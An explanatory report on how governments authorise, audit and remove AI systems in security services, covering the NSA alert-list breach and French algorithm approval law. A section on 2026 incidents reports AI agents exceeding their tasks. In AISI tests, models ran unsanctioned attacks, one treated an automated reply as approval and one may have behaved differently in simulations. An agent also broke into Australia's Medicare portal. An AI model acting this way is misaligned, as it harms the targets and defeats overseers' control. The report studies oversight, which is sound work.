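# Government accountability for AI in security services: who can authorise, audit and remove a system

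## AI in security services and the three powers over it

Security services are a state's intelligence agencies and armed forces, together with the parts of other departments that do national security work. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that works out from the data it receives how to produce a translation, a prediction, a recommendation or an action. Security services often use AI for the same reasons as banks and hospitals do, but they run it on classified networks, feed it material gathered by interception or surveillance, and may use the results to decide whom to watch or what to strike. Accountability for these systems depends on three powers: to authorise a system, to audit it, and to restrict or remove it when it exceeds its approval. Different people hold these powers in different countries, often under statutes written without AI in mind.

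### What the services use AI for

An early public inventory of AI uses in national security came from a study that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned from a defence think tank. In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) sorted the possible uses into office administration, cyber security and support for intelligence analysts. Support for analysts included machine translation, the analysis of individuals' behaviour, and the filtering of material from bulk collection, which gathers communications in large volumes rather than from one named person. Babuta and colleagues concluded that none of these uses could replace human judgement. Much of what agencies have disclosed since then fits the inventory, and the main additions are military targeting and AI agents.

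The simplest use of AI in security services is sorting. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who reviews the country's two intelligence agencies from outside, found that they use AI to speed up slow work such as triaging large, complex or unstructured data, which people then analyse (Horsley, 2026, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*). Sorting can still affect the analysis, because material that a tool ranks low may never reach a human reader.

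*Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024) collects examples from other countries, drawn from public sources. In late 2022, Canada's signals intelligence agency deployed a translation tool it had built, which its analysts can use on more than 100 languages. In a June 2023 speech, the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, said that MI5 uses machine learning to transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls, and described an analysis tool that helps staff assess whether someone who watches violent extremist videos poses a risk. By August 2024, the British, Australian and Canadian signals agencies had all acknowledged using AI in cyber defence to find malicious software and suspicious emails from patterns of activity.

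Target development is the work of finding, checking and describing what armed forces might strike. The US Department of Defense revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg reporters read the revised doctrine and described its new chapter on AI in an article that NDTV carried in June 2026. Currently, a human initiates each action, but the chapter anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and the doctrine keeps commanders responsible whatever tool they use. The chapter is therefore evidence of what the department expects to do, but only weak evidence of what it does now.

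An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, using software tools and accounts on a network. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced that the department was building an interoperable network of agents to give commanders faster access to information, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Agents make each of the three powers harder to exercise because they can act outside their limits, as commercial agents did in several incidents during 2026.

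Outside reviewers elsewhere have described more cautious use of AI. Horsley found that neither New Zealand agency had let AI make decisions or had relied on AI outputs to make them, and Australia's inspector-general reported much the same about six agencies in May 2024. The Australian finding is more than two years old, and neither finding covers the much larger American services, which are reorganising to use more AI. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered faster procurement. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reported in September that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, plans an AI mission centre, and that the CIA has opened an office to deal with companies such as Amazon and Google.

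### The people and institutions involved

The head of the agency runs it and decides day to day which tools it uses. A minister, or in the United States a cabinet secretary, directs the agency and answers for it politically. Some countries also require a judge or an independent commissioner to approve the most intrusive activities. This approval is valuable because the person giving it has no stake in the operation.

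Other actors mostly review what has already happened. In the United States, an inspector general is an auditor and investigator inside a department or agency who also reports to Congress. New Zealand uses the same title for an office outside the agencies. A national audit office examines how public bodies spend money, which can lead it to a failing or unused system that nobody else has questioned. A parliamentary committee takes evidence from the agencies, often in private, and may influence their budgets and the law. Judges, commissioners and committees are oversight bodies when they review an agency's conduct from outside its chain of command.

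The supplier that makes or hosts the model also belongs on the list, although no constitution mentions it. Anthropic, for example, provides AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. A supplier may know more about how a model behaves than the official who approved it, and may control the model's updates.

The Geneva-based security governance centre DCAF also counts civil society and the media among the overseers. Its *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: access to staff, sites and classified information; independence from the services and from political interests; discretion with secrets; and authority to investigate, including the power to compel testimony under oath. Newspapers meet few of these conditions other than independence. A minister has access and authority, but also an interest in the agency's success.

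### Authorise, audit, remove

Authorising a system means permitting its use for a stated purpose, on stated data and within stated limits. The system's mandate consists of those terms, its approved version and the actions it may take. Permission usually consists of several separate approvals. A legal authorisation is permission under a statute or warrant for an intrusive activity, such as analysing intercepted communications. In US government usage, an authorisation to operate is a named official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a given system on a given network. An agency can need both, and can hold one without the other.

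New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017 does not expressly address AI, so whether a use is lawful depends on what the agency does with the tool. According to Horsley, an agency needs no authorisation to test a tool on dummy data. It needs a warrant to use AI to assist covert surveillance in a private place, but the warrant authorises the intrusion, not the use of AI as such. On that reading, an agency could replace the model behind a warranted activity with a far more capable one without a new warrant, unless the existing warrant restricted the tool.

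Auditing a system means examining it and its use under a legal right of access to records, systems, premises and staff. The agency may refuse access only on grounds stated in law. This right of access distinguishes an audit from a briefing, in which the agency chooses what to show. For AI, the relevant records include those showing the version in use, the data it received, the instructions and permissions it had, and what people did with its output.

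Removing a system means taking it out of service, along with its copies, access credentials and connections to other systems. Switching off the program may be enough for a translation tool, but an agent with its own network accounts takes more work because a copy or a live credential can remain after the program is switched off. Restriction, the milder form of removal, is an order that narrows what a system may do while it keeps running, for instance by cutting it off from one database.

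One person rarely holds all three powers, so one holder can act without another knowing. This happened in New Zealand, although public accounts do not describe the system involved as AI. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, hosted a foreign agency's spy operation for several years without telling its own minister, the NZ Herald reported. The agency had in effect authorised the system alone, and the minister could hardly have restricted or removed a system that the agency had not disclosed. Horsley, who had the power to audit, later found that the agency kept poor records, provided too little training, and could not see what the system was helping to enable, including any military targeting. He called it "improper" for the agency to have decided without going to the minister, according to the Otago Daily Times.

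### Why general AI law mostly stops at the door

In other parts of government, general AI law provides some of these powers. The European Union's AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk. Systems for high-risk uses, which include many in policing, education and recruitment, must meet requirements for quality, transparency, security and human supervision. They must also be evaluated before they are first used and again during their life. The EU's AI Office can investigate possible breaches.

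Very little of this applies to the security services. Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* preserves the member states' competences over national security. It also excludes any AI system, modified or not, that an agency, a private contractor or anyone else supplies or uses exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. The exclusion extends to systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes. A European service could therefore take a commercial model, alter it, or have an American company run it abroad, and stay outside the Act in each case. The 2026 amendments to Article 2 left this paragraph unchanged. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and, for defence, the role of public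 international law in that field.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that if a service shares a system with the police, the Act applies to the police use. A supplier to both would have to build two versions or make one that complies, and she doubts that a separate national security version would be profitable. She also argues that the exclusion conflicts with EU case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity and applied EU law where a state imposes duties on private companies. On her reading, data protection law still governs a system that processes personal data originally collected by internet providers. The argument is stronger for data that companies must hand over than for a model that an agency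 buys under an ordinary contract, because the purchase imposes no duty on the seller. Until a case reaches the Court, the European Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to read the exclusion.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes the EU states and many others, adopted an AI treaty in May 2024. Article 3 of its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) treats national security and national defence differently. The exclusion for national security is optional and conditional. A state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the treaty altogether. The explanatory report to the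 final treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) describes both exclusions and adds that interference with human rights on national security grounds must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, and that dual-use systems remain covered so far as they serve other purposes.

The convention contains a modest version of each of the three powers, which the exclusions take away. Article 16 provides for testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant modification, which comes close to a rule for systems that change after approval. Under Article 14, bodies with the right of access receive documentation on systems that could significantly affect human rights, and affected people get enough information to contest decisions and a way to complain. Article 16 also requires states to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that are incompatible with human rights.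 A state that relies on the national security exclusion has none of these obligations under the treaty, though it may have similar ones under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no such general exclusion. EU law does not fill the gap, since, according to the EU text on EU Monitor, the Union will implement the convention mainly through the AI Act.

In the United States, executive policy sets the boundary between civilian and national security AI rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 left the National Security Council to develop separate AI guidelines for the military and the intelligence agencies. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The civilian rules now in force, set out in the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, also exclude national security systems, which are government computer systems that serve intelligence, military command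 and weapons or hold classified information. The United Kingdom had no general AI statute, and so no exemption from one, when Horsley surveyed the field in 2024.

### What secrecy changes

When a benefits office uses a faulty algorithm, the people it harms usually notice, because a payment stops or a letter arrives. They complain, some appeal, and a journalist may find enough of them to show a pattern. A person wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's sorting tool will seldom learn that the tool exists. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a set of public commitments, includes a channel for challenging decisions informed by algorithms. Many government departments have signed it, but the two intelligence agencies have not. Horsley accepts that the Charter's wording suits bodies that work in the open, and found that the agencies' internal policies reasonably match its principles as far as practicable.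 The channel for challenging decisions is the hardest principle to match, because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about.

The press sometimes helps, as Bloomberg's account of the targeting doctrine shows, but reporters depend on leaks and unclassified papers. The newest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018. Institutions with security clearance have to do most of the work that complaints and news coverage do for other public bodies, and they have to look for problems without anyone having reported one.

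Independent oversight bodies can only review the AI tools they know about. A working group of overseers from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) made this point in 2023, and Horsley drew on its work a year later. At that time no rule required an agency to mark intelligence that came from AI, so a flawed output could pass into a report, and from there into an operation, without a label to alert a reviewer. Tools from partner agencies are even harder to oversee, because the agency using one may not understand how it works. Commercial secrecy is a further obstacle when a supplier will not disclose how its product works. Oversight bodies also struggle to hire people who understand AI, can obtain a security clearance and will accept a public salary.

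DCAF concludes that secrecy leaves the quality of oversight "almost entirely dependent on the good will of the intelligence services". This fits the stage when an overseer has yet to learn that a system exists, but goes too far once the overseer knows about the system and can enter premises and compel testimony. At that earlier stage, an accurate register of systems is more useful than another investigative power. In his 2026 review, Horsley found guidance on AI tools spread across the agencies' document systems and asked for one authoritative, current and easily found source of information on each tool. The agencies have given an expert advisory group the job of creating a central repository of the systems in use and reporting to his office, among others.

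## What a mandate is and when a system exceeds it

A system's mandate is usually spread across several documents. A judge may have decided what the system is for, a network security official what it can connect to, and a shift supervisor what it does today, without any of them having read what the others wrote. Anyone who claims that a system has exceeded its mandate therefore needs to specify which limit it exceeded and who set that limit.

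### Four layers of permission

The legal layer of a mandate is the statute, warrant or court order that permits the activity. It sets the purpose, and often whose data the agency may use and what evidence it needs to do so. As with New Zealand's surveillance warrants, it seldom specifies the software.

Technical approval covers the network a system runs on, the databases it can reach and the version tested. In the United States, much of this falls under the authorisation to operate, which does not determine whether any particular search is lawful.

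Operational tasking is the instruction for a particular job, such as a commander's written order or one sentence that an analyst types to an AI agent. It is usually the least formal layer, and it matters most for agents because they work out for themselves how to carry out the instruction.

The supplier's terms are the contract and usage rules under which a company provides a model. They can forbid uses that the law allows. Suppliers enforce some of these rules inside the product with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block prohibited activity. Whether these terms belong in a mandate is debatable. A company has no public authority over an intelligence agency, and an agency that ignores its terms breaks a contract, not a surveillance law. But an official who approves a commercial model may have relied on the classifiers when judging the risk, so switching them off can also undermine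 the technical approval.

An action is within the mandate only if all four layers permit it. Suppose an engineer copies a translation tool to a second network. The tool still translates the calls that the warrant covers, for the analysts who asked for them, but its technical approval applies only to the first network, so using it on the second exceeds the mandate.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a case in which AI agents used access they had been given to do things outside their task. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that the institute had identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. According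 to the institute's incident report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Willison was not surprised, given those settings. On 1 October AISI published an account of security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work.

### The NSA alert list

One of the best-documented cases of a security service's automated system exceeding its mandate predates today's AI. From 2006 to 2009, the NSA ran software that compared incoming telephone records with a list of identifiers, mostly telephone numbers. This matching program breached a court order every day, even though it never changed itself.

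On 24 May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US surveillance applications, first allowed the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk. The records gave details of calls, such as their routing, date and time, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people who were not under investigation, so the court adopted a condition that the government had proposed. The NSA could access the "archived data" only by starting from an identifier, and only if facts supported a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the identifier was associated with particular terrorist groups.

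The NSA had already built its alert list to help analysts decide what to look at first, and it began running the list against the new records as they arrived. Counterterrorism staff received an alert when an identifier on the list matched a record. The software could then trace the identifier's contacts through the archive automatically if the identifier had already met the court's standard; otherwise, a member of staff had to assess it first. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list (about 11%) had met the standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March gives these figures, which it took from the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009).

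The NSA had much of the authority it needed. It was lawfully collecting the communications of the unapproved foreign identifiers under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs most foreign intelligence work. Its lawyers had cleared the procedures for the list on 25 May 2006, the day after the court's first order. The next day, the head of the counterterrorism organisation had the list rebuilt to cover only the groups named in the court's order. But permission to collect an identifier's communications under the executive order did not include permission to compare the identifier with records obtained under the court's order, as the government conceded in its memorandum.

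The court did not know this, because the NSA had told it the opposite. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the first report on the programme and described every identifier on the list as meeting the standard. He asked colleagues to check that everything he had written was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected the description, and the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report up to December 2008. The NSA also misreported the size of the list, giving the court a count from a different table, its historical record of identifiers assessed against the standard. By November 2008 that count was 27,090, far more identifiers than the alert list contained two months later.

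The breach came to light on 9 January 2009, when lawyers from the Department of Justice visited the NSA for a briefing, asked how the alert process worked, and noticed that the answer did not match the reports. Justice Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the programme, but the NSA had no record of anyone raising the point there. The NSA confirmed the discrepancy on 14 January, and the department notified the court the next day. The agency then tried to repair the software, but loaded the wrong list, and shut the process down on 24 January.

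In a declaration attached to the memorandum, General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, gave the court an explanation that is also directly relevant to more complicated systems. He wrote that, from a technical standpoint, "no single person" had a complete understanding of the system's architecture. The operational staff who knew how the list worked and the lawyers who described it to the court had also unknowingly used the same words to mean different things. Alexander found no sign that anyone had meant to mislead the court, and the judge did not find otherwise. Lawyers, an inspector general and a compliance office had all been reviewing the programme, but they concentrated on searches of the stored archive and paid little attention to the step before it.

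### Excess, error, misuse and vague limits

An error within the mandate is a wrong result from a permitted action. If the software had matched an approved number to a misdialled call, the lead would have been worthless, but the comparison would still have been within the mandate. One way to tell error from excess is to ask whether the mandate would have allowed the action if the result had been correct.

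By that test, the alert list exceeded its mandate even when it produced useful leads. The NSA reviewed all 275 reports it had issued from the telephone records and found none based on contacts traced from an unapproved identifier. In one case, though, an unapproved identifier set off an alert, a supervisor then judged that it met the standard, and the resulting report gave the FBI 11 new identifiers to investigate. The government could fairly say that the check before contact tracing had worked, but the comparison that produced the alert was still outside the court's order.

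Malfunctions are harder to classify, because people naturally describe them as errors. In its March 2009 order, the court mentioned a separate matter in which the NSA had installed a filter to stop a collection system from gathering more than it was allowed. In January 2009 the agency discovered that the filter had not worked since the site began operating the previous July. Nobody had chosen to collect the extra material, but the NSA had no right to it, however accurately the system recorded it, so the fault had caused the system to exceed its mandate. The cause affects who should answer for the breach and how to repair it, but not whether a breach occurred.

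A system can also exceed its mandate by making too many errors, if the mandate sets a standard of accuracy. For example, an official might approve a face-matching tool on condition that it wrongly matches no more than one person in a thousand. A version with a higher error rate breaches its technical approval, although each wrong match on its own is only a mistake.

In misuse by a human operator, the system works as approved but a person uses it for a purpose nobody approved, such as when an officer looks up a former partner in a surveillance database. A case from the NSA's telephone-records programme is harder to classify. Over five days in April 2008, 31 NSA analysts searched the records using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the court's standard. This looks like misuse because the analysts typed the searches themselves, but they did so "without being aware" that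 they were searching the restricted records. The NSA suspended their access for more training and changed the tool so that analysts had to switch on access to those records and acknowledge doing so. Most of the fault lay in the original tool's design, which let trained staff cross a legal boundary without noticing.

After the redesign, breaches looked more like the operators' own doing. One analyst had not installed the new version and searched with five unapproved identifiers. Two others used 280 between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new safeguard in place, and the NSA withdrew their access. The court still called the searches inadvertent and cited them as evidence that the safeguard did not work. In an opinion of October 2018, which the Intercept published as *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers* (2018), the same court examined improper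 searches by FBI personnel in another surveillance programme. It held that the FBI's procedures, as implemented, did not meet the requirements of the statute or the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Repeated misuse can therefore be evidence that the safeguards and procedures for using a system are inadequate.

Some mandates are so loosely worded that no action could exceed them. The NSA came close to claiming this about its mandate for telephone records. Its staff had read "archived data" in the agency's usual sense, as data stored in its analytical databases, so the court's standard did not seem to apply to records that were still arriving. The court held that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided where to store the records and when to archive them, so it could have postponed the restriction indefinitely, making compliance "merely optional". The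 NSA also argued that its procedures resembled those for its other collection, but this did not persuade the judge. If so, he reasoned, the NSA had treated these records like any others, when the special restrictions were the reason it was allowed to have them.

A limit is too vague if nobody can describe, before the system runs, an action that would breach it. In April 2006, before the court's first order, the NSA's inspector general suggested writing the alert process into the order for clarity, but the agency did not adopt the suggestion. Adding one paragraph would have made the court decide then whether to approve, narrow or refuse the alert list.

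### How the court restricted the programme

On 28 January 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked who in the executive branch had known about the unapproved identifiers, and whether it should use its contempt powers or refer anyone for investigation. The government replied that this kind of contempt requires a wilful violation, and that the staff had followed their lawyers' advice. It asked the court to leave the programme's authority unchanged, arguing that the agency had made repairs, that the records had intelligence value, and that the court had previously preferred to add safeguards rather than cancel permission.

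Judge Reggie Walton accepted only part of this. The NSA's wider review had already found a second tool that had searched the records with unapproved identifiers from May 2006 until 18 February 2009, more than a month after the first notice to the court. Walton doubted it would be the last discovery. He wrote that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying. He acknowledged that a court supervising collection on this scale has to rely heavily on the government to monitor itself, but said he no longer had the confidence this required.

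His order of 2 March let the NSA go on collecting the records but barred it from using them, with a few exceptions. Technical staff could open the data to check its integrity and to build and test safeguards. For intelligence purposes, the government had to ask the court's permission case by case. If the government found an imminent threat to human life, it could search first, but it then had to notify the court in writing by 5 p.m. on the next business day, explaining the threat and its grounds for suspecting the identifier it had searched for. To regain normal access, the government had to report on its review of the whole system, show that its technical repairs had passed testing, and submit a sworn statement from the director of the FBI explaining the programme's value.

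Three days later the court continued these limits in *FISC Order BR 09-01*. But on 30 April the NSA told the Department of Justice that analysts were still searching and storing the records in breach of the court's rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a collection of case records. The order restricted the system but did not remove it. As a result, the NSA continued to gather the records of people under no suspicion, while for a time it could make little use of them.

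### AI agents outside their task in 2026

The alert list ran the same unapproved comparison every day, so anyone who read its procedures closely could have found the breach. An AI agent, by contrast, may exceed its task in one run but not in the next. The public evidence on this comes from test systems and from agents that companies ran themselves, not from systems that security services use in operations.

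AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The tests took place in a simulation and touched no live system, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which exist to block such activity. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of the result, since a model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently there. It still thought it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

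If the true breach rate is 6.3% and each run is independent, an official deciding whether to approve an agent has a slightly more than 50% chance of seeing no breach in ten trial runs. The official would need about 46 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A short, successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay within its task.

Unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an AISI finding that Astra acted maliciously in simulated environments up to 12% of the time when it was ambiguous whether internet access was in scope. Some of those runs may resemble the NSA's "archived data" case, where the people who set the limit had not made it clear. But when AISI rewrote the instructions in its September tests to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment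 were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets outside that scope, which clearly exceeded its mandate.

The tests also exposed a weakness in how an agent obtains wider permission. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reported that Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had identified the reply as probably automated in its reasoning. The two older models never requested permission. An agent that requests permission is easier to supervise than one that does not, but only if the tasking names the people who can widen its permission and a standard reply does not count as their approval.

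OpenAI's own figures show the opposite. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Without production safeguards, Sol exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as stronger at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different situations. The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI had trained away the failures it knew about and left the underlying problem in place. That is plausible, but differences between the two test designs could account for much of the gap. For an approving official, this means that a supplier's score applies to the situations in the supplier's test, and an agency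 may use the model in others.

Newer models also arrive quickly, and by December AISI was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That test measured how well the model could attack a simulated network, not whether it obeyed limits, so the September rates should not be assumed to apply to the newer model.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending went beyond its task on a live government system. It was working without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another institution. On 19 June it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance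 scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said that its review found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The job was ordinary, and a break-in exceeds an instruction to research public spending even if the instruction doesn't mention break-ins. Only the Australian government, not the company, could have allowed access to the non-public files. Likewise, within a state, an analyst at one agency cannot authorise an agent to enter another department's database by giving it a task.

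The Australian government did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, but the message went to an address for public tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email, Information Age reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

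## Approval by ministers, judges and independent commissioners

To do something as intrusive as tapping a phone or copying the traffic on an undersea cable, an agency usually needs legal authorisation from a minister, a judge, an independent commission, or two of these in turn. They consider whether the intrusion is necessary for a purpose the law recognises, and whether it is proportionate, meaning that the expected benefit justifies the harm to privacy.

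Most of these approvals let the agency choose the software, even when a model selects the few hundred connections, out of many millions, that a human will look at. France has gone further than the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands or Germany towards approving the analytical system itself.

### How France approves an algorithm

Article L. 851-3 of France's Internal Security Code allows the "automated processing" of data passing through telephone and internet companies' networks. Parliament rewrote the article through Article 32 of *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026 actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), a law mainly about military spending. The National Assembly adopted the law on 1 July 2026, and the president signed it on 16 August. Six services may request this processing, including the foreign and domestic intelligence services, military intelligence and the unit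 that tracks illicit finance. The processing is used to detect connections that could reveal foreign interference, threats to national defence, terrorism, or serious trafficking in drugs and weapons. The article does not mention AI, and it covers hand-written rules as well as trained models.

The French Prime Minister decides on each request. The authorisation must specify the algorithm's design parameters, which determine what it looks for. These parameters must be relevant to the algorithm's purpose and may include full web addresses only under extra conditions. According to *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (Thillaye, 2026), a commentary on the bill by a member of the National Assembly, the algorithm is built after the authorisation. The *groupement interministériel de contrôle*, an office under the Prime Minister, designs it to fit the services' needs and the approved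 criteria. On this account, the Prime Minister approves a specification, and somebody must later check that the finished algorithm matches it.

Only that office may run the program, and it must immediately destroy whatever the program does not flag. The intelligence services cannot see the data going through the program, but the office still answers to the Prime Minister, who signs the authorisation.

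Before deciding on a request, the Prime Minister must ask for the opinion of the CNCTR, the independent commission that oversees French surveillance techniques. For most techniques, the commission has 24 hours to respond, or 72 if a panel or the full commission considers the request. If it doesn't respond in time, it is treated as having given its opinion. A first request for an algorithm always goes to the full commission, which has 30 days, or 45 if the parameters include web addresses. If the commission misses that deadline, the Prime Minister may authorise the algorithm, but nobody may run it until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled.

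A negative opinion from the commission does not bind the Prime Minister, who may authorise the algorithm anyway after giving reasons for disagreeing. The case then goes to the Conseil d'État, and the algorithm cannot start until the court rules. The Prime Minister can cite urgency to start using other techniques at once, but Article L. 851-3 rules this out for algorithms. The commission can therefore force a court decision but cannot veto the system by itself. According to Thillaye, the court has 24 hours to rule on a system that the commission may have studied for 45 days. This short deadline weakens the review, because the judge will probably have to rely heavily on the commission's written reasons.

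The first authorisation lasts two months, and each renewal can last up to four. A program that runs for a full year needs at least three renewals. Each renewal request must state how many detections the program made and analyse their relevance. If the program uses web addresses, the request must also justify their use again. The commission has seven days to respond. The Conseil d'État recommended this period when it reviewed the bill, and the enacted law includes it, although the government had kept to 72 hours.

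These figures provide a good deal of information about false alarms but almost none about missed threats, because the connections the program did not flag no longer exist. The article also sets no minimum accuracy. If a program had flagged 200 connections in two months and 190 had proved irrelevant, the commission and the Prime Minister would have to decide for themselves whether the other ten justified another four months.

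The services may identify the people concerned by a detection only if the Prime Minister or a delegate authorises it, again after an opinion from the commission. They then have 60 days to use the data before it must be destroyed. The ban on pleading urgency applies to running the algorithm but not to this second step.

### Access to the program and notice of changes

Under Article L. 851-3, the French commission (CNCTR) has "permanent, complete and direct" access to the automated processing and the data it uses. This access is both an audit right and a condition of the approval. It allows the commission to compare the description of the software with the program itself, which the American court in the NSA alert list case could not do because it had only the agency's description.

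The commission must also receive notice of every modification to the processing or its design parameters. Retraining a model on newer data would change the processing even if the approved criteria stayed the same, so the duty should apply. But the commission can respond only with recommendations, and the article sets no deadline for the notice. During the debate on a 2024 law against foreign interference, *Amendement No CL10*, by Pic, Saulignac and colleagues, would have required the commission's consent for changes, but it failed.

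A change that takes the program outside its authorised parameters would exceed the mandate and need a new decision from the Prime Minister. The gap concerns changes within the parameters, because the French procedure requires 30 days of review for the first model but only a notice for its replacement, even though two models can follow the same specification and flag different people. The duty to give notice also assumes that the people running the program know it has changed, which is less certain if the program can alter itself.

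Article L. 851-3 applies only to data in transit on the companies' networks. A French service does not need an authorisation under the article for a model it buys to translate, rank or summarise material it already holds. Most everyday uses of AI in intelligence work are of this kind.

### The Constitutional Council's ruling of 2025

The French parliament first allowed these algorithms in 2015, only against terrorism and as an experiment due to end in 2018. Building one proved difficult, and the first authorisation came on 12 October 2017. According to the law committee of the Sénat, the upper house, parliament made the power permanent in 2021 and let the programs use full web addresses, partly to allow new uses such as detecting cyberattacks. A 2024 law added foreign interference and threats to national defence for a trial period. Article 15 of a 2025 law against drug trafficking would have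 added organised crime.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, struck down all of Article 15 on 12 June 2025 because of its provisions on web addresses. Unlike a phone number, which shows who called whom, the full address of a web page can show what somebody was reading. The Council held that parliament had allowed the analysis of such data "generally and indiscriminately" for organised crime, with no condition on what the addresses might reveal. By the same reasoning, it also removed the use of web addresses from the existing Article L. 851-3, for every purpose. The services had been allowed to use them since 2021 and could not do so again until the new law of August 2026.

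The Council acknowledged that the CNCTR supervised the algorithms continuously. But according to its commentary on the decision, quoted by Thillaye, parliament could not rely on the commission's supervision alone as a safeguard and had to define the types of data much more precisely itself. The decision is directly relevant to proposals to hand the problem of AI in intelligence to an expert body, because the French statute failed for leaving the choice of data open even though the CNCTR had complete access to the programs.

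The rewritten article lets a program use three kinds of web address. The first leads to material connected with a threat, such as the pages of a terrorist group's website. The second leads to something that there are serious reasons to believe people are using for a threat, such as a discussion group that terrorists are known to use. The third needs only "technical characteristics" likely to reveal a threat. In *Amendement N° CL21*, Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues called this third category particularly broad and tried unsuccessfully to delete it.

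They had a point, at least for trained models, because almost any regularity that a model learns from the form of web addresses could count as a technical characteristic. The other two categories require officials to identify particular sites, which a reviewer can check one by one. The addresses must also be strictly necessary, and the commission gets 45 days to examine them, but these safeguards again rely on the commission, which the Council had warned against.

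More than sixty members of parliament challenged the new law before the Council, partly on privacy grounds. *Loi de programmation militaire* (2026), a hostile account in the left-wing paper Informations ouvrières, reports that the Council upheld the contested provisions without reservation on 6 August 2026. Social Mag's *LPM : le Conseil constitutionnel valide les dérogations écologiques sans filet* reports that six articles were challenged and lists wider powers of digital surveillance among those the Council upheld. Neither report identifies the algorithm article by number, so both are weak evidence that the Council has settled the question of the "technical characteristics".

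Unless parliament votes otherwise, the wider purposes expire on 1 July 2029 and the algorithms may again be used only to prevent terrorism. The government must report to parliament by 1 January 2029 on how it has used the article for those purposes. An earlier report, on foreign interference and national defence, was due by 1 July 2026, but the president signed the law after that date.

The parliamentary intelligence delegation, a small committee with access to secrets, receives a version of both reports that presents the algorithms in use. *Amendement N° CL25* (Iordanoff, Amirshahi et al., 2026), which the National Assembly's committee adopted, had asked only for examples of their use. The delegation says it had already looked at the algorithms in the first months of 2026 (Délégation parlementaire au renseignement, 2026). It is unusual for any legislators to have seen the software before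 a vote on whether to renew a power over it.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Germany

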